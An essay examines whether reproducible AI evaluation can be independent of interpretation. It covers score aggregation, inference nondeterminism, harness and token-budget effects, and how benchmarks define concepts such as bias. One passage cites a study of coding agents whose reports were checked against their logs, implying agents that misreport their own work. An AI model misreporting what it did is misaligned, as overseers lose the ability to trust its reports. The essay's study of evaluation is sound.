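# Whether reproducible evaluation can be independent of interpretation

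## The question and the parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a procedure that assigns a score or a verdict to something by a stated method. Examples include school examinations, crash tests, and the tests that companies and governments run on artificial intelligence (AI) models. Evaluators usually want the procedure to be reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it gets the same result. Many also want the result to be free of the evaluator's own opinions. Philosophers and historians of science have long argued over whether making a procedure reproducible also frees its result from those opinions. The argument is now most active in AI testing, where consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and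 Technology (NIST) that closed in March 2026.

Take two invented AI assistants, A and B. An evaluator tests both on five behaviours and gives each behaviour a score out of 100.

| Behaviour | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 90 | 80 |
| Says when unsure | 65 | 85 |
| Declines harmful requests | 95 | 85 |
| Answers sensitive but harmless requests | 65 | 80 |
| Follows the requested format | 90 | 85 |
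| Equal-weight mean | 81 | 83 |

B scores two points higher, and every rerun gives the same table. Someone who doubts that B is the better assistant therefore gains nothing by repeating the test and has to question some other part of the procedure.

### The steps behind a result

Six steps lie behind the statement that B is better.

1. Run the test. The evaluator puts prompts to both assistants and stores what they write. The software around the model during the test, known as the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits.
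2. Define the concept. Somebody decides what property the test should measure, here something like "being a good assistant".
3. Choose behaviours. Five behaviours stand in for the concept. Others, such as tact or speed, do not appear.
4. Grade. A person, a program or another AI model decides how well each answer meets a criterion, that is, a stated rule for what counts for or against the assistant.
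5. Combine. The evaluator turns five scores into one, in this case by a plain average.
6. Conclude. Somebody reads 83 against 81 as showing that B is better.

In practice, evaluators decide what to measure and how before they run a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to settle first why they are testing, then what they want to measure, and only then which existing tests to use and how to run them. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. According to the guidance, the purpose of an evaluation shapes every later decision. A firm that screens job applicants by software may care most about not missing strong candidates or about keeping weak ones out, and the same records can favour different software depending on the aim. The guidance does not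 cover how to interpret results, which is roughly the last of the six steps.

The steps can go into a single expression:

*R* = *F*(*x*; *c*, *S*, *g*, *w*, *k*)

Here *R* is the result and *x* is the recorded behaviour, meaning everything the two assistants wrote during the run. The other letters stand for choices: the definition of the concept (*c*), the selection of behaviours (*S*), the grading rules (*g*), the weights (*w*) and the rule for drawing a conclusion (*k*). For A and B, the total is a weighted sum in which each of the five grades counts for one fifth, and *k* is the rule that the assistant with the higher total wins.

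Determinism means that *F* returns the same value whenever *x* and all the choices stay the same, but it doesn't determine what those choices should be. If the evaluator leaves out "says when unsure", the means become 85 for A and 82.5 for B, and A wins on every rerun, as B did before.

The notation makes the parts look more separate than they are. The definition *c* isn't used in the arithmetic, but it shapes the selection, the grading rules, and the name given to the total. The record *x* also depends on *S*, because it contains answers only to the selected questions.

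### Deterministic, reproducible, reliable, valid

A procedure is deterministic if the same inputs and settings always give the same output. It is reproducible if others who follow the stated procedure get the same result, exactly or within a stated margin. Neither property guarantees the other. A program on a company's private server may be deterministic even though no outsider can run it. A simulation that draws fresh random numbers is not deterministic, but two teams that run it can get results that agree within a stated margin.

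Fields define "reproducibility" differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. It uses "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery had defined the two terms the other way round. Recomputing the means for A and B from stored answers is clearly reproduction in the Academies' sense. Asking the assistants the same questions again is harder to classify, because the answers are new.

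Researchers must also decide what counts as "consistent". The National Academies observe that for most computations one can reasonably expect two runs to agree to the last bit, but that in some settings researchers accept any result within a range, which they can set only once they understand where the numerical variation comes from. Researchers in those settings therefore make a small judgement about how close is close enough before anyone interprets the results.

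Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different graders, agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is named after.

A measurement can have the first three properties without the fourth. Suppose a bathroom scale is set two kilograms too high. A person who weighs 70 kilograms will see 72.0 every time, and so will anyone else who reads the dial. The measurement repeats perfectly but is always wrong. The National Academies illustrate the same point with arrows clustered tightly in the outer ring of a target, and add that accuracy can only be judged against a known standard of truth. The scale's owner could find the fault with a reference weight, but an evaluator of assistants has no reference assistant of known goodness to compare against.

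In AI testing, the fault can be much harder to see. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat evaluation as inference from observed responses to properties that nobody can observe directly. The textbook's opening chapter, *Validity*, describes an imagined coding benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). Its rankings barely change between runs, and it passes every consistency check. But its items came from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are reproducible, but the inference that these models can code is false. Adding more items of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A systematic fault can even raise reliability. If models consistently prefer a certain answer position on a multiple-choice test, the scores agree with one another while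 partly measuring that preference.

The chapter also adopts psychometrician Denny Borsboom's demanding definition of validity, by which a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Many causal structures can produce the same scores, so nobody can establish validity from the scores alone. Evaluators must argue from outside evidence, which is interpretation in the ordinary sense.

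### The separation claim and the selection objection

Defenders of the separation claim hold that measurement can be deterministic while evaluators state the judgements behind it separately and openly. In the strongest version, they accept that judgement enters every part of a test's design but argue that each judgement can be a written input to *F*. Two people who disagree about B can then find the input responsible, replace it and recompute from the same records. A critic who finds formatting trivial can delete that row and see B's lead grow from 2 points to 3.75, while one who rejects "says when unsure" will find that dropping it puts A ahead. If *F* gave a different result on every run, neither critic could tell whether a change in the result came from their different judgement or from noise.

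Openness also helps people find errors. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, as the National Academies point out, but publishing the code lets other people find the fault. An attempt to reproduce earlier economic results exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers used. Philosophical arguments also support the claim. They concern whether a scientist can report a measurement without endorsing the values that shaped it.

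A similar division of labour already appears in official drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method proposed in August 2026, in which NIST supplies a four-stage procedure and each organisation uses it to build an assessment around its own objectives.

The selection objection is that choosing which behaviours count already fixes the answer, however reproducible the rest is. It applies even when the evaluator is honest. Once the records and the other rules are in place, the choice of behaviours determines the output of *F*. Of the 31 possible selections from the five behaviours, 18 favour B, 10 favour A and 3 produce a tie. Publishing the selection does not undo its effect, because most readers will see 83 and 81 and never look at the list. Recomputation helps a critic only with behaviours that somebody recorded. If A flatters its users and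 B does not, but nobody tested for flattery, changing the weights will not reveal the difference.

The wish for a repeatable result can influence what evaluators choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading creates pressure to measure properties that machines can readily score, at the expense of the property the evaluator cares about. A program can check whether an answer follows the requested format, but it is much less clear that it can check whether an answer to a sensitive question helped the person who asked. An evaluator who insists on identical results therefore has a reason to prefer the format test before considering which behaviour matters more. The network advises treating automation as a design decision in its own right and checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

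The objection overreaches in one respect. Selection fixes the outcome only together with *x*, and an evaluator who commits to five behaviours before anyone has run the test may not know which assistant those behaviours favour. Committing in advance therefore protects against rigging, but not against bad choices or contestable judgements, which are choices on which informed people can disagree without either side having made a mistake of fact or logic. Both positions accept that *F* is repeatable and that people choose its inputs. They disagree about how much an evaluator gains by making a contestable judgement visible when it still decides the result.

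### Mechanical objectivity and distrust

The wish for results without an interpreter is much older than AI. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the illustrated books anatomists and botanists used to learn what a typical specimen looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in judging which skeleton or flower was characteristic of its kind. From the middle of the nineteenth century, their successors came to see this judgement as a temptation to resist. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity. It required scientists to refrain from interpreting, and they used cameras and self-recording instruments where their self-restraint might fail.

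Even with a camera, an atlas maker still had to decide which objects to show and from which viewpoint. Rudolf Grashey, who was completing an atlas of X-ray images of normal bodies in 1905, did not think that any single picture could represent the normal. He printed striking rare variants to mark its boundaries and relied on the reader to decide whether a patient fell within them. Surgeons, who feared that X-rays would be used against them in malpractice suits, complained that moving the tube or the plate changed the picture, and one New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to the placement. Daston and Galison write that the new techniques "shifted rather than eliminated" the suspected sources of subjectivity. Much like Grashey, an evaluator who publishes the five scores for A and B but declines to average them leaves the reader to weigh them.

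Some atlas makers departed from the ideal. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings was openly intended to train readers to diagnose by eye, using "subjective criteria". Daston and Galison's later book *Objectivity* (2007) treats trained judgement as an alternative to objectivity with its own place in the history.

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that institutions insist on impersonal rules in response to distrust. Experts under suspicion calculate by rule because they lack the secure standing that would let them use their discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that their work was an art of interpretation and that figures alone often mislead. Regulators, who feared for investors' confidence, pressed for standard categories and largely won.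 The US Army Corps of Engineers came under similar pressure over dams. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, and when electricity companies and railways attacked the Corps's figures in public hearings, the engineers had to spell out their methods. Looking back 25 years after the book, Porter stresses that the engineers took up the calculation reluctantly and that his story is more about distrust than trust.

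One of Porter's cases is close to the A and B table. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation was to decide which agency got the project. Each agency measured benefits by its own method, and Porter reports that the methods led to contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Officials sought a uniform method for every agency. This would give both agencies one figure to check and limit each one's room to favour its own projects, a considerable gain when neither trusts the other. But using the same method would not show that it counted the right benefits.

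### Three readings of "independent of interpretation"

People on both sides use the phrase "independent of interpretation" in at least three senses, and the answer may differ for each.

In the most demanding sense, independence means that no interpretation enters at any step from the definition to the conclusion. It is hard to see how a score named after a concept could meet this standard. Even A's score of 90 for answering correctly depends on someone having decided which answers are correct.

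In a weaker sense, an evaluation is independent of interpretation if it needs none after the criteria are fixed. The separation claim requires only this weaker sense. Whether an evaluation meets it depends on how detailed the criteria are. For example, if a criterion is "says when unsure" and an assistant writes that a treaty dates "probably from 1912, but check", the grader has to decide whether that counts. With a list of accepted phrases, whoever writes the list would make that decision instead.

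"Independent of interpretation" can also describe the result rather than the procedure. A conclusion is independent in this sense if it holds under every reasonable set of choices. B's lead over A fails this test if it is reasonable to leave out "says when unsure". Other conclusions might pass. For example, an assistant that scored below B on all five behaviours would rank below B under any selection from the five and any positive weights, though a sixth behaviour or a different grading rule could still change the order. The strength of such a conclusion depends on which choices count as reasonable, and people can disagree about that too.

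## Making a test run repeat exactly

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, although running the test looks like the easiest of the six steps to make deterministic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

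### How rounding changes an answer

Computers hold most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230 and four 4s. If it adds the 4s one at a time, the first step gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The same happens with the other three 4s, and the total stays at 1,230. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16, and 1,230 plus 16 is 1,246, which it rounds to 1,250. If this total is the model's score for one candidate token and a rival token scores 1,240, the rival scores higher only when the 4s are added one at a time.

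Real models often use numbers only slightly more precise than these. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point out that BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds 1.00012 to 1.0. They also show where two runs of the same model diverge. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. One changed token can alter the whole answer, because the model chooses each later token based on the text so far.

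The order of addition can change between runs because of batching, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together on a graphics processor (GPU). Each GPU core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. The order of addition therefore changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues give another common explanation, that a GPU performs many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. Horace He and his colleagues dispute this, noting that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and return identical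 bits each time.

A server of this kind is deterministic, yet its users get varying answers to the same request. If every user sent exactly the same requests again, in the same batches, the outputs would match. But an evaluator controls only one user's requests, and the other users' traffic is an unrecorded input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also distinguishes these two properties, since a computation can be deterministic for a given batch but still depend on which batch a request lands in.

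### The Thinking Machines experiment and its successors

He and his colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a person marking for accuracy would have passed either one, but a program looking for the word "Queens" would have passed only the first.

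Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that contain long sums so that each request's numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The lab measured the slowdown separately, on a smaller Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. A thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the three operations. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the code, so these times are weak evidence of how small the slowdown could be.

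One prompt to one model also gives little indication of how much batching disturbs an ordinary test. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Detent*. When they changed only the load on a server, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Changes to that many answers hardly matter when two models are 20 points apart, but could matter a good deal when they are one point apart.

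Follow-up work has mostly been about how much determinism slows models down. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Its rival vLLM has one too. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that a single request needing determinism forces every other request in the batch through the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. Xin and colleagues found that the existing deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system keeps many of the fast routines, fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice between them, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The developers measured their own system, but if others confirm the figures, evaluators who run models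 on their own machines will have little reason to reject determinism as too slow.

Batches are only one of the hidden inputs. Servers also save intermediate results for text they have processed, and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that no batch could vary. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. With it switched on, a Qwen model's output diverged from the recomputed version in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% for a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight. When the experimenters restored the saved state before each run, runs with reuse and runs with recomputation each repeated exactly, but the two still differed from each other. On a set of mathematics problems, switching reuse on led the model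 to solve some problems it had previously missed and miss others it had solved, with no detectable change in the total. An evaluator who looks only at totals would miss this, though for many purposes it wouldn't matter.

### Rerunning, redoing and retesting

One way to reproduce a test is an identical rerun, which uses the same software, machine and settings. If the results differ, the likely cause is an uncontrolled input, such as the batch or the saved state.

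A rerun by another team is harder, because the second team has to rebuild the conditions from a description. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) gave the same models the same questions through six inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They kept the hardware, prompts and batch size fixed. On one set of mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with one engine and 61.87% with another, and neither score varied across twelve random seeds. Two teams could therefore each get a perfectly repeatable result and still differ by almost 17 points. Pape and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to default settings that a careful user can correct. But they also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used, so the second team often doesn't know which engine's settings to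 match.

The type of GPU can also affect the output. Routines that remove the effect of the batch still give different bits on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to fix this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every type rounds in the same way. Exact agreement is already possible on machines with the same type of GPU. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a repeat run on another rented machine with the same model of GPU and a newer driver, in which every token matched the earlier output on all 80 tasks.

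A new test of the same claim deliberately changes the questions, the software or the method, so its output can't be identical and isn't meant to be. For example, an earlier study reported that saved results change individual answers without changing the total, and experimenters later found the same pattern in different software. Such agreement is better evidence for a general claim than a matching rerun, because the two studies share fewer possible mistakes.

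### The value of an exact match, and its limits

Exact repetition makes faults easier to find. If an engineer changes one line of the test code and an answer changes, that line is responsible, whereas on a noisy system the engineer would need many runs to be sure. Exact repetition also allows stricter auditing, because an outsider can recompute a developer's reported output and compare it bit by bit. Xin and colleagues note that third parties cannot do this on ordinary servers. Comparisons between models also become more reliable. Assistant B's two-point lead over assistant A would be weak evidence that B is better if B's own score moved by three points whenever the server was busy.

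But a score that repeats exactly may still depend on the choice of hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran several models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small DeepSeek model on a set of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of the accuracy across the twelve was 9.15 percentage points. It was only 1.04 points on a larger set of 500 problems, and it fell to zero on the competition set when the team used 32-bit numbers. An evaluator who picks one of the twelve combinations and eliminates all remaining noise will get the same score every time, but that combination is no more correct than the other eleven. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that, where the budget allows, evaluators do several runs with some randomness left in and report the mean with error bars. The results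 no longer repeat exactly, but they show how much the score varies.

When a test run repeats exactly, any error in its procedure repeats too. In a study of coding agents by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the analysis scripts reproduce their output byte for byte, but the AI model that checked the agents' claims against their logs accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder rejected. The researchers found this by reading the logs themselves, and they drew no conclusions from that measure.

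### Two harnesses, one model

To repeat a run exactly, an evaluator has to fix every setting, and someone has to choose the values. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

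The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but effort doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with Provider Adapter, which also cost less than Standard at every level.

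ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and the same information about the game. Each model must decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to do. The other harness measures how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

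OpenAI had made the case for that second question in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With the reasoning kept and old messages condensed, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should compare models under these settings because its products use them. The company has an obvious interest in the higher score, but a customer deciding whether to buy the product would still have good reason to prefer it.

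On the Standard harness, "like for like" therefore means that all models get the same interface, which may suit some models better than others. Tailored harnesses remove that handicap, but comparisons between companies then also measure the quality of their memory software. Rerunning either test won't show which comparison a reader needs. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, as a defender of the separation claim would, but readers can still lose the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage did the same.

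### How long to let a model try

Most evaluators also cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of varying that cap in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8% of the tasks in AISI's collection of narrow cybersecurity tasks. A low cap mostly cuts off long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would need. A failure on such a task may mean only that the evaluator stopped the run too soon.

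The token cap has a large effect on the time horizon, a popular summary figure. AISI defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the leading models on cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the estimated pace of progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the higher cap. Two analysts could run the same models on the same tasks with different caps, repeat their own results every time, and publish quite different accounts of how fast AI is improving.

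AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single number. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators should state how a model may use its budget, because one long attempt and several short ones can give different results. For this one setting, a curve answers the selection objection well, since readers can look up the budget that fits their purpose. But a curve is expensive to produce, and someone still has to decide where it ends. If the score is still rising there, the last value is only a lower bound. More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

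### What the international guidance standardises

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should apply the same criteria, scoring guides and graders to every model they compare, because otherwise they may be measuring differences in the grading. It says the uniformity of prompts and settings should depend on the goal. Evaluators who want to know whether a prompt works better for one model than for another should hold prompts and settings constant. Those who want to know what a model is capable of may need to adapt them, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do. The guidance would thus allow both of ARC Prize's harnesses, for different purposes.

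Adapting prompts lets evaluators tune a test until the result looks right. To guard against this, the network wants them to tune on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

Beyond this, the document mainly standardises what evaluators record. They should keep full logs of inputs and outputs, and note the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code, and all settings for prompts, generation and scoring. The network warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, partly because of batching, and that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it. It therefore advises running several trials per question and stating a margin of uncertainty, so that results are reproducible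 within a margin rather than bit for bit.

Although the network leaves out interpretation, some of its advice prepares for that step. Defining precisely what is being measured limits the claims that evaluators can later make from the score. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, with their reasons, so that readers of the record can judge whether the final version was a "fair" test of the model (the quotation marks are the network's).

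## Defining the concept to be measured

An evaluator who has logged every setting and can repeat every run still has to decide what the score measures. This is easy for height but much harder for bias, reasoning or safety, because people mean different things by these words and each meaning leads to a different test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that social scientists have faced the same difficulty for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. They want AI evaluators to adopt a social science method.

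### From a broad concept to a number

The method, adapted from Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The broadest is the background concept, everything people associate with a word. Evaluators narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things people can observe. They use this definition to build a measurement instrument, which includes the test questions, the instructions for graders and the rules for adding up scores. Applying the instrument produces the measurements. In the notation used for assistants A and B, the explicit definition is *c*, the instrument is roughly *S*, *g* and *w* together, and the measurement is *R*.

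Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. An evaluator might limit the test to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Readers would still apply a general phrase about threats to dignity in their own ways, so the evaluator consults research on language and lists specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. To complete the definition, the evaluator states how the patterns combine, for instance by counting every occurrence. The evaluator decides only afterwards whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will do the counting.

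Working in this order separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. A disabled reader who objects that the list omits a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational", is disputing the definition and doesn't need to understand any code to do so. If an auditor finds a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, the fault is in the instrument, and the auditor can prove it without taking a view on what "demeaning" means.

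This provides much of the support that the separation claim requires, although the levels affect one another. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that cost and feasibility often lead evaluators to revise the definition. For example, a team may drop a pattern if crowdworkers can't recognise it reliably.

### Two tests of bias

"Bias" can mean prejudging a person or giving groups unequal outcomes. Working through the four levels from each meaning produces a different test.

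| Level | Bias as prejudgement | Bias as unequal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Bias | Bias |
| Explicit definition | Assuming something about a person because of their group when the text leaves it open | Making a favourable prediction more often for one group than for another |
| Instrument | Multiple-choice questions about ambiguous scenes, where "not answerable" is correct | Descriptions of people, with a prediction of high or low income for each |
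| Measurement | Share of correct answers | Gap between groups in the rate of high-income predictions |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of test. One question in the benchmark BBQ mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The text doesn't settle this question, though it does settle others in BBQ. DecodingTrust-Fair lists a person's attributes, including race, gender, age and education, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

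Suppose an assistant answers "not answerable" to 96 of 100 ambiguous scenes, and predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It looks almost unbiased on the scenes but shows a 20-point gap between men and women on incomes. Neither result contains an error. If the men described really do earn more, the income predictions may be accurate. Whether it is biased to use unequal facts accurately depends on how bias is defined.

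Other definitions conflict more directly. Another benchmark Desai and colleagues used defines fairness as distinguishing between groups when the context calls for it, so a model that ignored group membership would do badly on it.

### Skipping the definition

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype in general terms but don't specify what to look for. Their designers relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding. Workers might disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Each worker then supplies a definition that nobody records. A critic can't replace an unrecorded input, so the separation claim fails at this step.

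Even technical-sounding concepts need a definition. Evaluators who test whether a model regurgitates its training data must decide whether regurgitation requires 30 matching tokens or 50, and whether a translation counts. Wallach and colleagues note that these decisions can have significant consequences, because regurgitation is central to disputes about copyright and privacy. Mathematical ability also needs a definition. Branford and Kraft (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Trap* that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model is in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking.

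A scoring rule can determine by default which concept a benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biological, chemical and computer security, and scored refusals as wrong answers. One Claude model refused 666 of 1,000 questions. Under this rule, a model that knows the answer but withholds it scores the same as a model that doesn't know it. That is reasonable for measuring what a user can get out of the model, but misleading for measuring what the model knows.

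A definition can also spread without each new user choosing it. Branford and Kraft cite RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automatic scorer called Perspective to rate toxic language. They report that the scorer has become an accepted standard despite its known biases, and that larger collections of tests include it. Anyone who runs such a collection adopts Perspective's definition of toxicity, probably without considering another.

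### Concepts that people keep disputing

Writing down a definition doesn't oblige others to accept it. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) starts from a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. The two sides agree on what would make it an oil painting, so they can settle the dispute by examining the paint. If they argue over whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree on what would make it one.

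Gallie called a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves disputes about its proper use. Such a concept carries a value judgement. Calling something art, for example, gives it credit for an achievement. That achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders. Each side knows that others use the word differently and can give reasons for its own use. A dictionary definition wouldn't settle the dispute, because neither side has misunderstood the word.

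Fairness plausibly fits this description. It is a term of praise, and its parts include equal treatment, equal outcomes and attention to relevant differences. People can dispute how to rank these parts. Harm is similar, except that it is a term of blame. People who agree on every likely effect of a frank answer about drug doses may still disagree about whether the answer harms the reader, because they weigh risk against the reader's freedom differently.

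In arithmetic, anyone who says that 7 × 8 is 54 is wrong. Evaluators can disagree about which problems to set and whether to allow a calculator, but those are disagreements about the purpose of the test.

Researchers disagree about how to define reasoning, but they might settle much of the dispute by using one test for drawing new conclusions and another for applying familiar methods. Dividing fairness into kinds helps less, because someone deciding whether to use a model for hiring still has to choose which kind matters most. An evaluator can state a definition of fairness so that readers know which kind the score measures, but can't expect them all to agree that it should be called fairness.

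### What benchmark papers define

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often researchers define what they measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. An AI model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

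They found a definition of the concept in 78.2% of the papers. They judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition. This sense of "contested" is weaker than Gallie's, since some of these concepts may only need more careful work. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested.

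Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a small gap between two models' scores is larger than the variation that a busy server or a different inference engine can cause.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but are less comfortable with interpreting the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The questions and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, and only the broader claim needs further argument.

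Reviewers had to judge whether a definition was contested, and most papers had only one main reviewer. When reviewers coded 46 papers twice, their average agreement across all questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages are therefore approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference, and it stops at 2024.

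### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

If two benchmarks labelled "bias" measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this in September 2026 with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely outscored the median one and four on which scores depended mainly on the form of the answer, which left 48. One benchmark in the second group was bAbI. The prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

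The researchers compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were near or below zero. On average, the correlation was 0.29 higher within capability labels than within safety labels.

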